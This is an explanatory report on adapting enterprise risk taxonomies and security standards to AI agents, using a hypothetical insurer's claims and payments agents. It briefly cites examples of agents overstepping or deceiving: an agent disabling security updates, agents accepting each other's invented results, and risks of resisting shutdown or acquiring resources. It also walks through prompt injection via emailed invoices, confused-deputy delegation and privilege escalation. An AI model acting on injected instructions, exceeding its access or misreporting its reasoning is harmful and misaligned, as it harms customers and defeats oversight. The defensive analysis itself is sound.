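# Updating enterprise risk taxonomies for agentic AI

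## AI agents, risk taxonomies and three kinds of risk

A risk taxonomy is an organisation's agreed list of the kinds of risk it faces. A bank's list might include fraud, system failure and legal liability. Staff file specific risks under those headings so that senior managers can compare them. Most organisations wrote their lists with employees, suppliers and conventional software in mind. Many now also run AI agents, in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with access to email, databases and payment systems. Updating a taxonomy for agents means working out whether the existing headings still sort risks usefully and what should replace any that don't.

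### How an agent works

A hypothetical insurer uses a claims agent that reads emails from policyholders, looks up their policies in a customer database and works out what the insurer owes. The claims agent then requests approval for the payment from a second agent, the payments agent, so no employee handles an ordinary claim.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe the loop that makes a system an agent. A language model plans how to make progress on the task, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome, and repeats. For example, when a policyholder writes in about a burst pipe, a claims agent plans to find the policy and queries the database. If the policy number matches no record, the agent has to plan again. It might search by surname or write back to ask for the right number, a choice no programmer specified in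 advance. A program that only passes each email to a language model and files the summary has no such loop, so Reid and colleagues would not count it as an agent.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework from Singapore's government technology agency and a Singapore university, lists four components of an agent: the model, instructions, tools and memory. The claims agent has standing instructions on which claims it may handle and how. Its tools are the mailbox, the database query and the channel to the payments agent, and its memory holds notes on earlier claims. It also needs credentials, the accounts and keys that let its tools work. The model only produces text. Ordinary software turns that text into a database query or a sent email, so the damage a bad decision can do depends heavily on what the credentials permit.

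An agent's instructions and the material it reads both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish its operator's instructions from instructions someone has typed into an invoice. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection. They hide instructions in content the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partners from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a phishing email that gets a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. Web pages can carry such instructions too. Insurers are particularly vulnerable because an agent that handles claims has to open mail from strangers.

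The other mechanism is delegation, which means passing a task, and often the authority to do it, from a person or an agent to another agent. The claims agent delegates when it asks the payments agent to approve a payment, and some agents can also create sub-agents and hand them work. The payments agent can release money but the claims agent cannot, so somebody has to decide what the payments agent may do at the claims agent's request. Reid and colleagues say that receiving agents tend to assume such requests are authorized, and suggest narrowing permissions at each delegation and checking authority again at every privileged action.

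### One risk in three documents

Suppose the insurer's security team fears that an instruction hidden in an emailed document could make the claims agent send customers' bank details to an outsider. That fear appears in a different form in each document that organisations use to manage risk.

The taxonomy does not mention the claims agent by name. It has a broad heading, such as "information security", and under it a narrower one, such as "unauthorised disclosure of customer data", which covers leaks through the claims agent, careless clerks and stolen laptops alike. The *Event Type Operational Risk Reference Taxonomy* (2019) has the same two levels. ORX, a membership body for banks and insurers, built it from the taxonomies of 60 member firms and found clear differences between them. Many firms had mixed causes and control failures in with events. The distinction between causes, events and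 impacts matters for the claims agent because the same leak could be filed under its cause (a malicious email), the event (a disclosure) or the impact (a regulator's fine). ORX keeps causes and impacts in a separate taxonomy. It offers its list as a reference that firms need not adopt in full, and in 2023 it added guidance on artificial intelligence and machine learning.

The risk register is the working record of specific risks, and here the claims agent does get a line of its own. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency, sets out a template for such a register. With most of its fields filled in for the insurer, and with invented scores, the entry might read:

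| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | Hidden instruction in an emailed document causes the claims agent to send customers' bank details to an outsider |
| Category | Information security: unauthorised disclosure of customer data |
| Likelihood | 5 out of 5 |
| Impact | 4 out of 5 |
| Exposure | 20 out of 25 |
| Response | Limit the agent's database account to the policyholder whose claim is open; hold outgoing emails that contain account numbers |
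| Owner | Head of claims |
| Status | Open |

A control framework, such as ISO 27001, the NIST Cybersecurity Framework or SOC 2, is a structured set of security requirements or outcomes. It applies to this insurer's agent only through general requirements, for instance that each account, whether a payroll clerk's or a backup server's, should have only the access its work needs. The security team turns the relevant requirement into a specific control, a measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe, and writes it into the "response" line.

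The category field determines what senior managers see. NIST recommends common categories because they let an enterprise add up risks from different departments. If the claims department files its agent under information security, marketing files a similar agent under "technology failure" and procurement files a third as a supplier problem, the board sees three modest risks in three places. NIST's template gives example categories taken directly from a catalogue of controls, such as "access control" or "audit and accountability". This is convenient, but a risk for which the catalogue has no controls will have no obvious category.

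### Scoring, and what remains after controls

NIST uses "exposure" to mean the product of likelihood and impact. Khoo and colleagues recommend a five-point scale for each. In one of their examples, a hypothetical research agent browses the web and could encounter prompt injection on a malicious site. They rate the impact 4 because a manipulated agent can cause harm beyond its own system and damage the company's reputation. They rate the likelihood 5 because the attack has succeeded in several real cases and an attacker needs no access to the system. The insurer's claims agent gets the same scores for much the same reasons, since anyone can send it an email.

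Khoo and colleagues instead have the organisation set a minimum for each number, rather than multiplying them. In the research example, a risk needs at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood before the team has to act on it. The two methods can disagree. A catastrophic risk of middling likelihood (5 and 3) has a higher exposure than a fairly likely risk of middling impact (3 and 4), at 15 against 12, but only the second meets both minimums and requires action. An insurer that fears rare, very large losses should know which method its risk team applies. Both methods depend on somebody's judgement about where on the scale a risk belongs.

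Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls. NIST, following COSO's enterprise risk framework, distinguishes the inherent risk that exists before management acts, the target residual risk that the organisation is prepared to accept, and the actual residual risk, which should not exceed the target. Suppose the insurer applies the controls in its register entry. Strangers still send hostile emails and some still fool the agent, so likelihood falls only to 4. Impact falls to 2 because the agent can now reach only one customer's record at a time. Exposure therefore drops from 20 to 8. If the target was 6, the head of claims must add a control, withdraw the agent from some of its work, or ask senior managers to accept more risk.

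Those second scores deserve less confidence than the arithmetic suggests. Khoo and colleagues point out that filters trained on past attacks may miss new ones, and that some risks arise only when capabilities combine, where a capability is a kind of action the agent can carry out on its own. For example, an agent that can read mail from strangers, search customer records and send replies could send a customer's bank details to a stranger. A register with one line per capability could score all three as modest risks and have no line for the risk they create in combination.

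### Three failures of the claims agent

Privilege escalation means gaining or using access beyond what the organisation authorised for the person, agent or task. The leak of bank details is an example. Before the insurer restricted the database account, the claims agent could read every customer's record, although each claim concerned only one policyholder. The database accepted every query because the credentials were valid, so the attacker did not have to steal a password.

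A second route is delegation. For example, an attacker injects a line into a repair invoice saying that a manager has approved payment to a new bank account. The claims agent cannot make payments, but it passes the request to the payments agent, which pays. Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy, in which someone without a permission gets a trusted party that has it to act on their behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar scenario with a procurement agent. The organisation gives the agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the agent did everything under its trusted identity. The scenario is hypothetical, so it illustrates the mechanism but is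 not evidence of how often this happens.

Opaque reasoning is decision-making whose actual causes nobody can reliably recover from the agent's logs or stated reasons. For example, the claims agent might refuse a burst-pipe claim and log gradual damage as the reason, then pay when a reviewer reruns the claim with only the customer's address changed. The address may have been the real cause, but the Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents can act differently on identical prompts, so the reviewer would need many reruns to tell. Reid and colleagues consider it well established that a model's written reasoning may not match the strategy it acts on, but they still rate that reasoning among the best tools for monitoring an agent. Opacity is therefore a matter of degree. It also undermines risk scoring, because an insurer that cannot tell why one claim was refused cannot say how likely the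 next wrongful refusal is.

The remaining kind of risk comes from interaction between systems. In a multi-agent system, two or more agents affect one another through their outputs or actions, whether by direct message or through a shared file. Suppose the claims agent misreads a plumber's invoice for £1,200 as £12,000. It sends the payments agent a message that it has checked the claim and found it in order. The payments agent confirms that £12,000 is under the policy limit and approves it. No attacker is involved, and both agents stay within their permissions. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a three-stage pipeline, with one agent to plan, one to execute and one to criticise. In that study, a flawed initial plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

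Their main remedy is the structured handoff, where agents exchange fixed fields such as claim number, policy number and amount instead of free text. That would expose a missing amount, but a wrong amount in the right field would still go through, so the insurer also needs to check the final payment against the original invoice. Risk managers have met this sort of problem before, and NIST already advises them to record combinations of risks and chains in which one event sets off another. It is harder to say how urgent the problem is with agents. When Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026, they found few that deliberately connected agents to one another, apart from coding tools that hand sub-tasks to worker agents. But agents that belong to different employees can still interact through shared documents and calendars, even if nobody designed a multi-agent system.

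### Where the new risks belong

Practitioners disagree about whether a taxonomy should fit agents into existing categories, give them their own list of threats, or classify them by what they can do. The insurer could file all of these failures under headings it already has, such as data disclosure, unfair treatment of customers and payment error. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners favour working within established cyber security frameworks. They argue that AI systems are IT systems and that access management, monitoring and incident response apply to them. Yet the same agencies warn that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents, and for threat modelling they refer readers to agent-specific taxonomies, including one from OWASP, a security community. Such a taxonomy gives prompt injection its own entry, whatever loss it leads to. Khoo and colleagues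 object that threat modelling is too complex for many developers without security training. They would start from the agent's capabilities, so that an agent that reads outside mail and also initiates payments faces more controls than one that only summarises the mail.

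## What ISO 27001, the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and SOC 2 cover and miss

Companies that already follow a security standard get contradictory advice about whether it covers their AI agents. McKinsey's *Deploying agentic AI with safety and security* argues that ISO 27001, the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and SOC 2 focus on systems, processes and people, and "do not yet fully account for autonomous agents". It recommends that companies revise their risk taxonomies to fill the gap. CertPro, a firm that audits companies against ISO 27001, agrees that the standard has no control specifically for agents but thinks none is necessary, because the existing controls apply to whatever processes the information. Each firm sells the service that its answer favours, so the provisions themselves are worth checking.

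### What each standard is and who checks it

ISO/IEC 27001, last revised in 2022, sets requirements for an information security management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to find and deal with its security risks. Its main clauses require the organisation to define which parts of the business the system covers, assess the risks there, choose controls, check that they work and correct what doesn't. Annex A lists 93 controls, grouped as organisational, people, physical and technological. The organisation compares its chosen controls with this list and records in a "statement of applicability" which controls it uses and why it has left out the others. It can also add its own controls. For example, an insurer could add one against hidden instructions in invoices.

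An accredited certification body then audits the result. *Guardians of Trust* (2023) describes two stages: a review of the organisation's documents and a site visit to check whether the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework is voluntary and has no certificate, so a company that claims to follow it is reporting on itself unless it hires someone to check. Version 2.0, published in February 2024, lists 106 outcomes an organisation should achieve, grouped under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. One outcome, for example, is that the organisation manages the identities and credentials of authorised users, services and hardware. Each organisation decides how to achieve the outcomes, and describes where it stands in a "current profile" and where it wants to be in a "target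 profile".

SOC 2 is a report that an independent accountant writes about a service organisation, a company that runs systems for other companies, such as a payroll processor or a cloud host. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants issued the current criteria in 2017 and revised the accompanying guidance in 2022. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and only security is compulsory. The company describes its system and controls, and the accountant gives an opinion on them. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the tests and any failures.

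The hypothetical insurer is more likely to receive SOC 2 reports than to commission one. If it buys its claims agent from a vendor, its procurement staff will probably ask for the vendor's report before they sign. *No Silver Bullet* (2025), a study of how small and medium-sized Danish firms demonstrate their security, found that some business customers will not work with a firm that lacks SOC 2 or similar documents. Several firms said the price of certification was a major barrier, and one had completed an ISO 27001 project without getting the certificate.

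### The provisions and the claims agent

McKinsey's description of the standards as focused on people is too narrow for identity and access. The NIST framework's identity and access outcomes (PR.AA) name services alongside users. The guidance that accompanies ISO's Annex A recommends separate approval and independent oversight for non-human identities. The guidance on SOC 2's access criteria (CC6) covers software as well as people. An auditor could apply any of these, as written, to the claims agent.

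Five controls in Annex A apply directly to the agent's account. A.5.15 requires rules on access, A.5.16 covers the life cycle of identities, A.5.17 covers passwords and keys, A.5.18 covers how the organisation grants, reviews and removes access, and A.8.2 restricts privileged access. Applied properly, these would give the claims agent its own account, with a named owner and access to one policyholder's record at a time. But many companies treat only system administrators' accounts as privileged. A security team that read A.8.2 that narrowly might never have applied it to the agent's original account, even though that account could see every customer's bank details. CertPro advises companies to review agents' access as often as they review privileged human accounts.

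These controls offer much less protection against the fraudulent repair invoice. When the claims agent passes on the request to pay a new bank account, the payments agent confirms that the message came from the claims agent and that the claims agent may request payments. Both checks succeed even though a stranger wrote the instruction, because neither check covers who wrote it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a similar hypothetical in which a procurement agent places forty bad orders. The agent has a valid identity, its role permits orders, and it acts within business hours, but its instructions came from a vendor's catalogue page. Access control relies on the assumption that whoever holds the credentials also decided what to do with them, which is sometimes false for an agent that reads outside mail.

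Separation of duties has a related weakness. Annex A requires it (A.5.3), and both the NIST framework and SOC 2 include it among their access provisions. In accounting, one clerk approves an invoice and another pays it, so that fraud requires collusion and the second clerk can catch the first one's mistakes. The insurer appears to comply, since one agent assesses claims and another releases money. But the two agents are less independent than an organisation chart would suggest, because the payments agent relies on the claims agent's approval of the invoice. If both run on the same language model, they may also misread the same invoice in the same way.

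Annex A requires organisations to produce, protect and analyse logs (A.8.15) and to monitor for anomalous behaviour (A.8.16). The NIST framework has a category for continuous monitoring (DE.CM), and SOC 2 criteria CC7 cover the detection and handling of security events. Suppose the insurer's log records that the claims agent's account opened a customer's file at 10:42 and sent an email at 10:43. That may well satisfy an auditor, but an investigator trying to find out why the agent sent the email would also need the message it had just read, the instructions it was running under and the version of the model. McKinsey recommends recording prompts, intermediate reasoning and changes in the agent's internal state. CertPro would add each handoff between agents and the identity on whose behalf the agent acted. The standards permit this level of detail but do not specify it, so auditors could differ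 on whether to require it.

Anomaly monitoring depends on a baseline of normal behaviour. A payroll program that queries the customer database is easy to spot, but the claims agent opens different records and writes different emails every day, so an email containing bank details looks much like its ordinary work. Although CertPro is confident in ISO 27001, it acknowledges that agents lack stable behavioural baselines and that compromised agent credentials rarely trigger the signals that identity software relies on.

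Supplier provisions apply to the companies behind the agent, including the model provider, the hosting platform and whoever wrote the connector to the mailbox. These provisions are controls A.5.19 to A.5.23 in Annex A, the supply chain category (GV.SC) in the NIST framework, and criterion CC9.2 in SOC 2. CertPro places hosted models under A.5.23, which covers cloud services, and says the insurer should have a plan for leaving a critical model provider. A.5.22 requires organisations to manage changes in what suppliers deliver, which is harder with a model than with a database. After the provider updates the model, the agent may start to decide borderline claims differently, even though the insurer's own software is unchanged and the provider's answers to last year's questionnaire are still accurate.

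Parties who have no contract with the insurer can also influence the agent. For example, a line in a plumber's invoice, received as an attachment, can redirect the agent. Supplier management does not cover the plumber, so the insurer would have to treat the invoice itself as untrusted.

| Provisions | How they reach the claims agent | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: ISO A.5.16, A.5.17; CSF PR.AA; SOC 2 CC6 | The agent has its own account, a named owner and keys that expire | Whoever holds the credentials decided on the action |
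| Access rights: ISO A.5.15, A.5.18, A.8.2; CSF PR.AA; SOC 2 CC6 | The account opens only the record for the current claim | An action within the permissions serves the purpose for which the insurer gave them |
| Separation of duties: ISO A.5.3; CSF PR.AA; SOC 2 CC6 | One agent assesses the claim and another releases the money | The two parties judge independently |
| Logging: ISO A.8.15; CSF PR.PS; SOC 2 CC7 | Every query, email and payment request leaves a record | A record of the action is enough to explain it |
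| Monitoring: ISO A.8.16; CSF DE.CM; SOC 2 CC7 | Software watches the agent's account for unusual activity | Normal behaviour is steady enough for misuse to stand out |
| Suppliers: ISO A.5.19 to A.5.23; CSF GV.SC; SOC 2 CC9 | Vendor checks and contracts cover the model, hosting and connectors | Everyone who can change the agent's behaviour has a contract and announces changes |

### Four meanings of "miss"

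Someone who says a framework misses agents could mean any of four things: the framework has no category for the harm; it has a category but no test specific to agents; it has a control, but one that depends on a person or on software that behaves predictably; or it has a control that would work, but the organisation never applied it. The distinction matters because the fourth problem requires someone to apply the control, and a new heading in the taxonomy won't help.

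Opaque reasoning is the clearest case of a missing category. In the burst-pipe example, the agent refused a claim, apparently because of the customer's address. ISO 27001 protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, but nobody saw data they shouldn't have or tampered with a record, and the system stayed up. The NIST framework has no outcome that covers the reasons for a decision. SOC 2 comes closest, because its optional processing integrity criteria concern whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. An auditor working to those criteria might catch the refusal of a claim that the agent should have paid. But if the claim was invalid anyway and the agent refused it because of the address, the result would be correct and the auditor would have no reason to object.

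CertPro accepts this boundary and assigns bias and transparency to ISO/IEC 42001, a separate management standard for AI. The insurer's own taxonomy may do better than the security frameworks, since it probably has a heading for unfair treatment of customers. But it lacks security controls to put beside that heading, and the security team may reasonably conclude that someone else is responsible for the problem.

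Prompt injection fits an existing category of control, but often no test covers it. Annex A of ISO 27001 requires security testing when an organisation develops software or brings it into service (A.8.29). The insurer can truthfully tell an auditor that it tests its applications even if nobody has ever sent the claims agent a hostile invoice. Standards bodies seem to have noticed the problem. NIST has begun adapting its separate catalogue of controls to agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees drafting standards for the EU's AI Act consider agents distinct enough to need dedicated attention. One question for those drafts is where in the system an organisation should enforce an agent's privileges.

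The gaps in covering interaction between agents are partly missing tests and partly controls designed for people. The plumber's misread invoice is a case of inaccurate processing, which SOC 2 covers if the company chose to include those criteria. But the criteria do not require the payments agent to check the original invoice. Separation of duties ought to catch the error, but it depends on the second party judging independently. In a comparable lending example from McKinsey, one agent misclassifies short-term debt as income, and the agents that score and approve the loan accept the figure. McKinsey classes this as a new kind of risk, which it calls a chained vulnerability. Risk managers will recognise the error from faulty spreadsheets, although a person reading a spreadsheet had some chance of noticing that the number was odd.

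The two cases of privilege escalation have different causes. The payment to the fraudster's account passes through a control that assumes the credential holder made the decision, and applying that control more strictly would not stop it. The leak of bank details results from a neglected control, since all three standards already call for narrower access than the insurer gave the agent. Darapaneni and colleagues say that most organisations treat software identities as service accounts, with long-lived credentials that nobody reviews, even though A.5.18 requires such reviews. CertPro describes agents that a business unit switches on, without formal review, inside software it already rents. These agents never enter the asset inventory, so the security team doesn't know about them and can't apply controls to them.

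Some of McKinsey's examples of novel risk also look like failures to apply existing controls. In one, a customer support agent sends a fraud detection agent more personal data than it needs, and the leak goes unnoticed because nobody logs the exchange. ISO 27001 control A.8.15 already requires logs. In another, an attacker forges the identity of a claims agent and a second system trusts it. This is an authentication failure that could involve any device, not just an AI agent.

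CertPro is right about a good part of the problem, and McKinsey is right that a substantial part remains after a company has applied everything in the standards. Nobody seems to know how large each part is. McKinsey reports that 80 per cent of organisations have encountered risky behaviour from agents, including improper data exposure and unauthorised access. That figure does not separate companies that had applied their existing controls from those that hadn't, so we can't tell from it whether the standards were inadequate or the companies hadn't followed them.

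### What a certificate shows

Customers ask vendors for certificates because an outsider can't see whether a vendor has applied its controls. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that an auditor found a working management system within a stated scope, but not that the risks are small. The standard allows the owner of a risk to accept what remains after treatment, so the insurer could record the claims agent's exposure at 20 out of 25, have the head of claims accept it in writing, and still conform.

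The statement of scope also matters. SolarWinds, an American company that makes network-monitoring software, publishes the wording of its current certificate. The certificate covers the management system for developing, maintaining, operating and supporting the company's products at eight named locations, in line with version 4.0 of its statement of applicability. A customer would also need that statement to find out whether a particular control applied.

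SolarWinds is also the usual example of how little assurance a certificate can give. Attackers got into the company's build environment, the system that turns source code into finished software, and inserted a backdoor into its Orion product. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) dates the intrusion to 2019. Darapaneni and colleagues explain that the attackers added the backdoor during the build, so the stored source code stayed clean and the company signed the infected updates with its own legitimate certificate. Some 18,000 customers installed the updates between March and June 2020, and the attackers went on to read email and documents in roughly a hundred organisations, including the US Treasury. Those organisations had their own intrusion detection and access controls, but none of them noticed the entry because it arrived as a genuine update from a trusted supplier.

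Darapaneni and colleagues also state that SolarWinds held ISO 27001 and SOC 2 attestations throughout the period of the compromise, but they cite no source. SolarWinds announced a SOC 2 Type II report for its Database Performance Monitor, and its *Your Data is Secure and Protected* lists ISO 27001 and SOC 2 for its Service Desk. Neither product is Orion, and neither document shows what the company held in 2019 and 2020. An attestation could have covered Orion's build system at the time without being public, since companies usually share SOC 2 reports only with customers under a confidentiality agreement. But the public evidence doesn't support the claim that certified controls failed in the Orion build.

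Orion itself had a better-documented certificate, under a different scheme. CCN (2019), Spain's national cryptologic centre, certified version 3.0 of the Orion Suite for Federal Government under the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which a laboratory examines a specific product against a written list of security claims. SolarWinds (2019) announced the result that March and presented it as proof that the suite met standards agreed for government use in 30 nations. The backdoor reached customers a year later, in updates that the laboratory had never examined. The certificate may have been entirely accurate about version 3.0, but it gave customers no assurance about later updates.

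*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, citing later investigations, attributes the SolarWinds intrusion to lax access controls and poor monitoring of the build system. On that account, the company mostly failed to apply controls that would have worked. For its customers, the problem was closer to a failed assumption, because they had treated a valid signature as evidence that the supplier meant to ship the code.

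The insurer faces the same difficulty when the vendor of its claims agent produces a clean SOC 2 report. The vendor may have written the system description before it added the agent. The report may leave out the model provider's controls, which is allowed under the carve-out method, and the insurer would then need the provider's own report. It may also list controls that the insurer must operate, such as limiting what the agent's account can open, and the auditor's opinion depends on the insurer doing so. The report's dates matter more for an agent than for a payroll system, because a vendor can give an agent a new tool in an afternoon. A Type 2 report covering January to June contains no evidence about a payments connector that the vendor switched on in July.

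## The case for extending existing frameworks

The insurer could deal with these weaknesses by amending its existing framework. It would keep its taxonomy, risk owners and auditor, and rewrite only the controls whose assumptions do not hold for agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners favour this approach, and most of NIST's work on agents follows it.

### Why keep a single framework

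The language model is the only part of the claims agent that is new to the insurer's security team. The team already runs the mailbox, the database, the accounts and the network, and an attacker can reach the agent through any of them. A leak of bank details might involve a phishing email, a database account with too much access and a model that followed the wrong instruction, and only the last of these is specific to AI.

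Two old security principles work well even when one component is unpredictable, because neither requires anyone to predict what the model will do. Least privilege means giving each account only the access its work needs. A claims agent that can open only one customer's record at a time can leak only one at a time, whether the cause is a hostile email, a model error or a stolen key. Defence in depth means overlapping several controls so that no single failure is enough to cause harm.

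A separate discipline for AI risk would also divide responsibility. If the insurer set up an AI risk team with its own taxonomy and register, that team would own the risk that the model obeys a hidden instruction, while the access team would own the database account. Each team could rate its half of the risk as modest because it expects the other's control to work, and nobody would own the risk of a leak. Auditors would examine the same account twice, under two sets of requirements that might differ on how narrow its access should be. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* notes that many organisations already use NIST's controls and have procedures for planning and assessing them. Organisations would have to build up those procedures again for a new framework.

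Another reason to extend existing frameworks is that a new discipline might have to relearn what the identity field already knows. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from its identity specialists, describes early users of agents repeating mistakes that the field has spent decades trying to eliminate, such as giving agents their own passwords or keys that stay valid for years. Existing standards address much of this. OAuth 2.0, for example, lets a program act for a user with limited permission and without the user's password. The field has also learned which remedies fail. Attackers discovered that they could send an employee login prompts until the employee approved one to make them stop, and NIST expects the same fatigue in people whose agents keep asking for permission.

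Many practitioners seem to favor extending existing frameworks. NIST received about 650 responses to a paper on agent identity, and its identity lead, Ryan Galluzzo, said more respondents wanted standards to evolve than wanted a revolution, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. People who answer a NIST consultation probably use NIST's standards already, so they are not a neutral sample.

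EU legislators made a similar choice. The AI Act regulates AI systems in general and has no legal category for agents, so lawmakers don't have to update a definition of agents whenever the technology changes. Nannini and colleagues think the Act already addresses the risks of agents in principle, but that applying it to them requires dedicated analysis.

### What the six agencies recommend

In guidance published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners strongly recommend that organisations align agent risks with their existing security model. They sort those risks into five categories.

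| Category | What it covers | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Excessive access and stolen or impersonated identities | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings, not just those of the person who asked |
| Design and configuration | Insecure choices made during design and set-up | A support agent relies on permissions checked once at start-up, so an attacker who takes over one component can use them |
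| Behaviour | Actions that nobody intended, including shortcuts and deception | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Failures that spread between connected components | Agents hand vague tasks back and forth until resources run short, then accept one another's invented results |
| Accountability | Difficulty in establishing what caused an action | Several agents approve a payment, and scattered logs do not show which one erred |

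These categories would work better as a checklist of causes for whoever writes the register entry than as additions to the insurer's taxonomy, because they mix causes with failures of control. ORX found this to be a common fault in its members' lists. The £12,000 payment for a £1,200 repair would fit under "structural" because one agent's error passed to another, and also under "accountability" if the logs were poor. In the insurer's own taxonomy, it is one event, a payment error.

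The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Organisations should also consider simpler options, including dropping a low-value process. An insurer that followed the guidance in full would not deploy the claims agent in its current form, because the agent reads bank details and its findings lead to payments. The insurer might still let an agent acknowledge receipt of claims.

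Security agencies' advice against giving agents access to sensitive data is hard to reconcile with the argument that agents are ordinary IT. Payroll software routinely handles bank details, and no security agency advises against that. The agencies attribute the difference to immature standards and to tests that only partly reflect real conditions. They say the resulting gaps make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security.

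The two positions are compatible if a framework is mainly a procedure for making decisions. Refusing a risk is a normal outcome of risk management, and the insurer can reach that decision with its existing register. That makes existing frameworks good enough to decide where an agent may work, but leaves open whether they can make the claims agent safe. The agencies' limit has also fallen behind practice. In their introduction, they describe agents that already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure, and the organisations using them need controls for sensitive uses now.

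### How an overlay adapts a control

An overlay is a set of controls selected from an existing catalogue and adapted for one kind of system. NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, contains more than a thousand controls and enhancements. It is mandatory for US federal agencies, but private companies can use it too. According to NIST, an overlay can select a control, modify it, supplement it with guidance, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves blank.

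For example, the catalogue's control on least privilege, AC-6, requires an organisation to give users, and processes acting on their behalf, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. An enhancement, AC-6(7), requires the organisation to review those privileges but lets it decide how often and for which kinds of user. NIST has not yet published an overlay for agents, so the version below is an illustration. Its ban on agents changing their own permissions and its check on every request come from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners.

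| Step | What the catalogue provides | What the insurer's overlay adds |
|---|---|---|
| Select | AC-6 is missing from the starting set for low-impact systems | AC-6 applies to every agent that can open customer records |
| Modify | Access necessary for assigned tasks | Access necessary for the claim now open, ending when the claim closes |
| Supplement | General advice about duties and system processes | Software outside the model checks every request; the agent cannot change its own permissions or delegate them without an expiry date |
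| Fill in values | Review privileges at a chosen interval, for chosen classes of user | Review all agent accounts every 30 days, and whenever somebody adds a tool |

The head of claims still owns the risk, and an auditor who knows AC-6 can test the adapted version. For example, the auditor could close a claim and then check whether the agent can still open the customer's record.

FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* gives a similar example from government. A procurement specialist may have access to several document stores, but an agent that summarises documents in one of them may need only read access to a specific dataset. The commentary argues that federal agencies can build on their zero-trust programmes, through which they have spent years strengthening identity checks and reducing standing access.

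The insurer still has to decide how much access the agent needs, which is harder than the table suggests. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which sets out NIST's planned work on agent identity, raises the question of how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions may be unpredictable at deployment. Suppose water from the burst pipe damages the flat below, which the same company insures. The claims agent may have a good reason to open the neighbour's record, but the adapted control would stop it. If the insurer relaxes the control to allow related claims, an attacker can try to persuade the agent that two claims are related. An overlay lets the insurer record its choice but does not make it easier.

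The adapted control also does not stop the fraudulent repair invoice, because the claims agent needs permission to request payment on an open claim. The overlay could add AC-3(2), a control that requires two authorised people to approve specified actions. The insurer might apply it whenever an agent asks to pay a new bank account. That would probably stop many frauds, but it would bring back the human work the agents had replaced. It also depends on the approvers reading what they approve, and they may stop doing so if the agent sends them fifty requests a day.

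### What exists and what is still in draft

NIST proposed overlays for AI systems in an August 2025 concept paper, and planned one for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. The project was first called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because an executive order had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The new name does not mean the project now covers more powerful systems. Earlier documents keep their old titles, so anyone looking for NIST's work has to search under both terms.

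On 2 December 2026, more than fifteen months after the announcement, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both agent overlays as proposed use cases, so organisations had no official agent overlay to adopt. Beyond the concept paper, the only draft material was an annotated outline for predictive AI, the kind that scores loan applications or recommends products.

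NIST's Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) extends the Cybersecurity Framework. It sets priorities among the framework's outcomes rather than adapting specific controls, as an overlay does. It covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and defence against attackers who use AI. The insurer could use it to decide which outcomes matter most for the claims agent, but would still have to find controls to achieve them.

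The identity project has moved faster than the overlays. Booth and colleagues list five areas of interest: identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to the people who delegate to them, logging their actions, and tracking where their prompts and data came from. The last of these matters most for the fraudulent invoice. But the six existing standards the paper proposes to use deal with identities, permissions and connections to tools, and none would show who wrote a line in an invoice.

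In October NIST followed the paper with ten design principles, including a separate identity for each agent, temporary and revocable access, and a record of actions that the agent cannot alter. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. It plans to test example systems in its laboratory and publish a practice guide. The article also quotes Galluzzo as saying that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when NIST starts this kind of work. This weakens the claim that the foundations already exist, at least for the harder parts of the problem.

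UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity has extended NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework that organises work under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The Berkeley profile keeps those functions and adds advice on risks particular to agents, such as acquiring resources without permission or resisting shutdown. Readers would not expect to find those risks in a security catalogue, so the choice of framework affects what an extension can cover.

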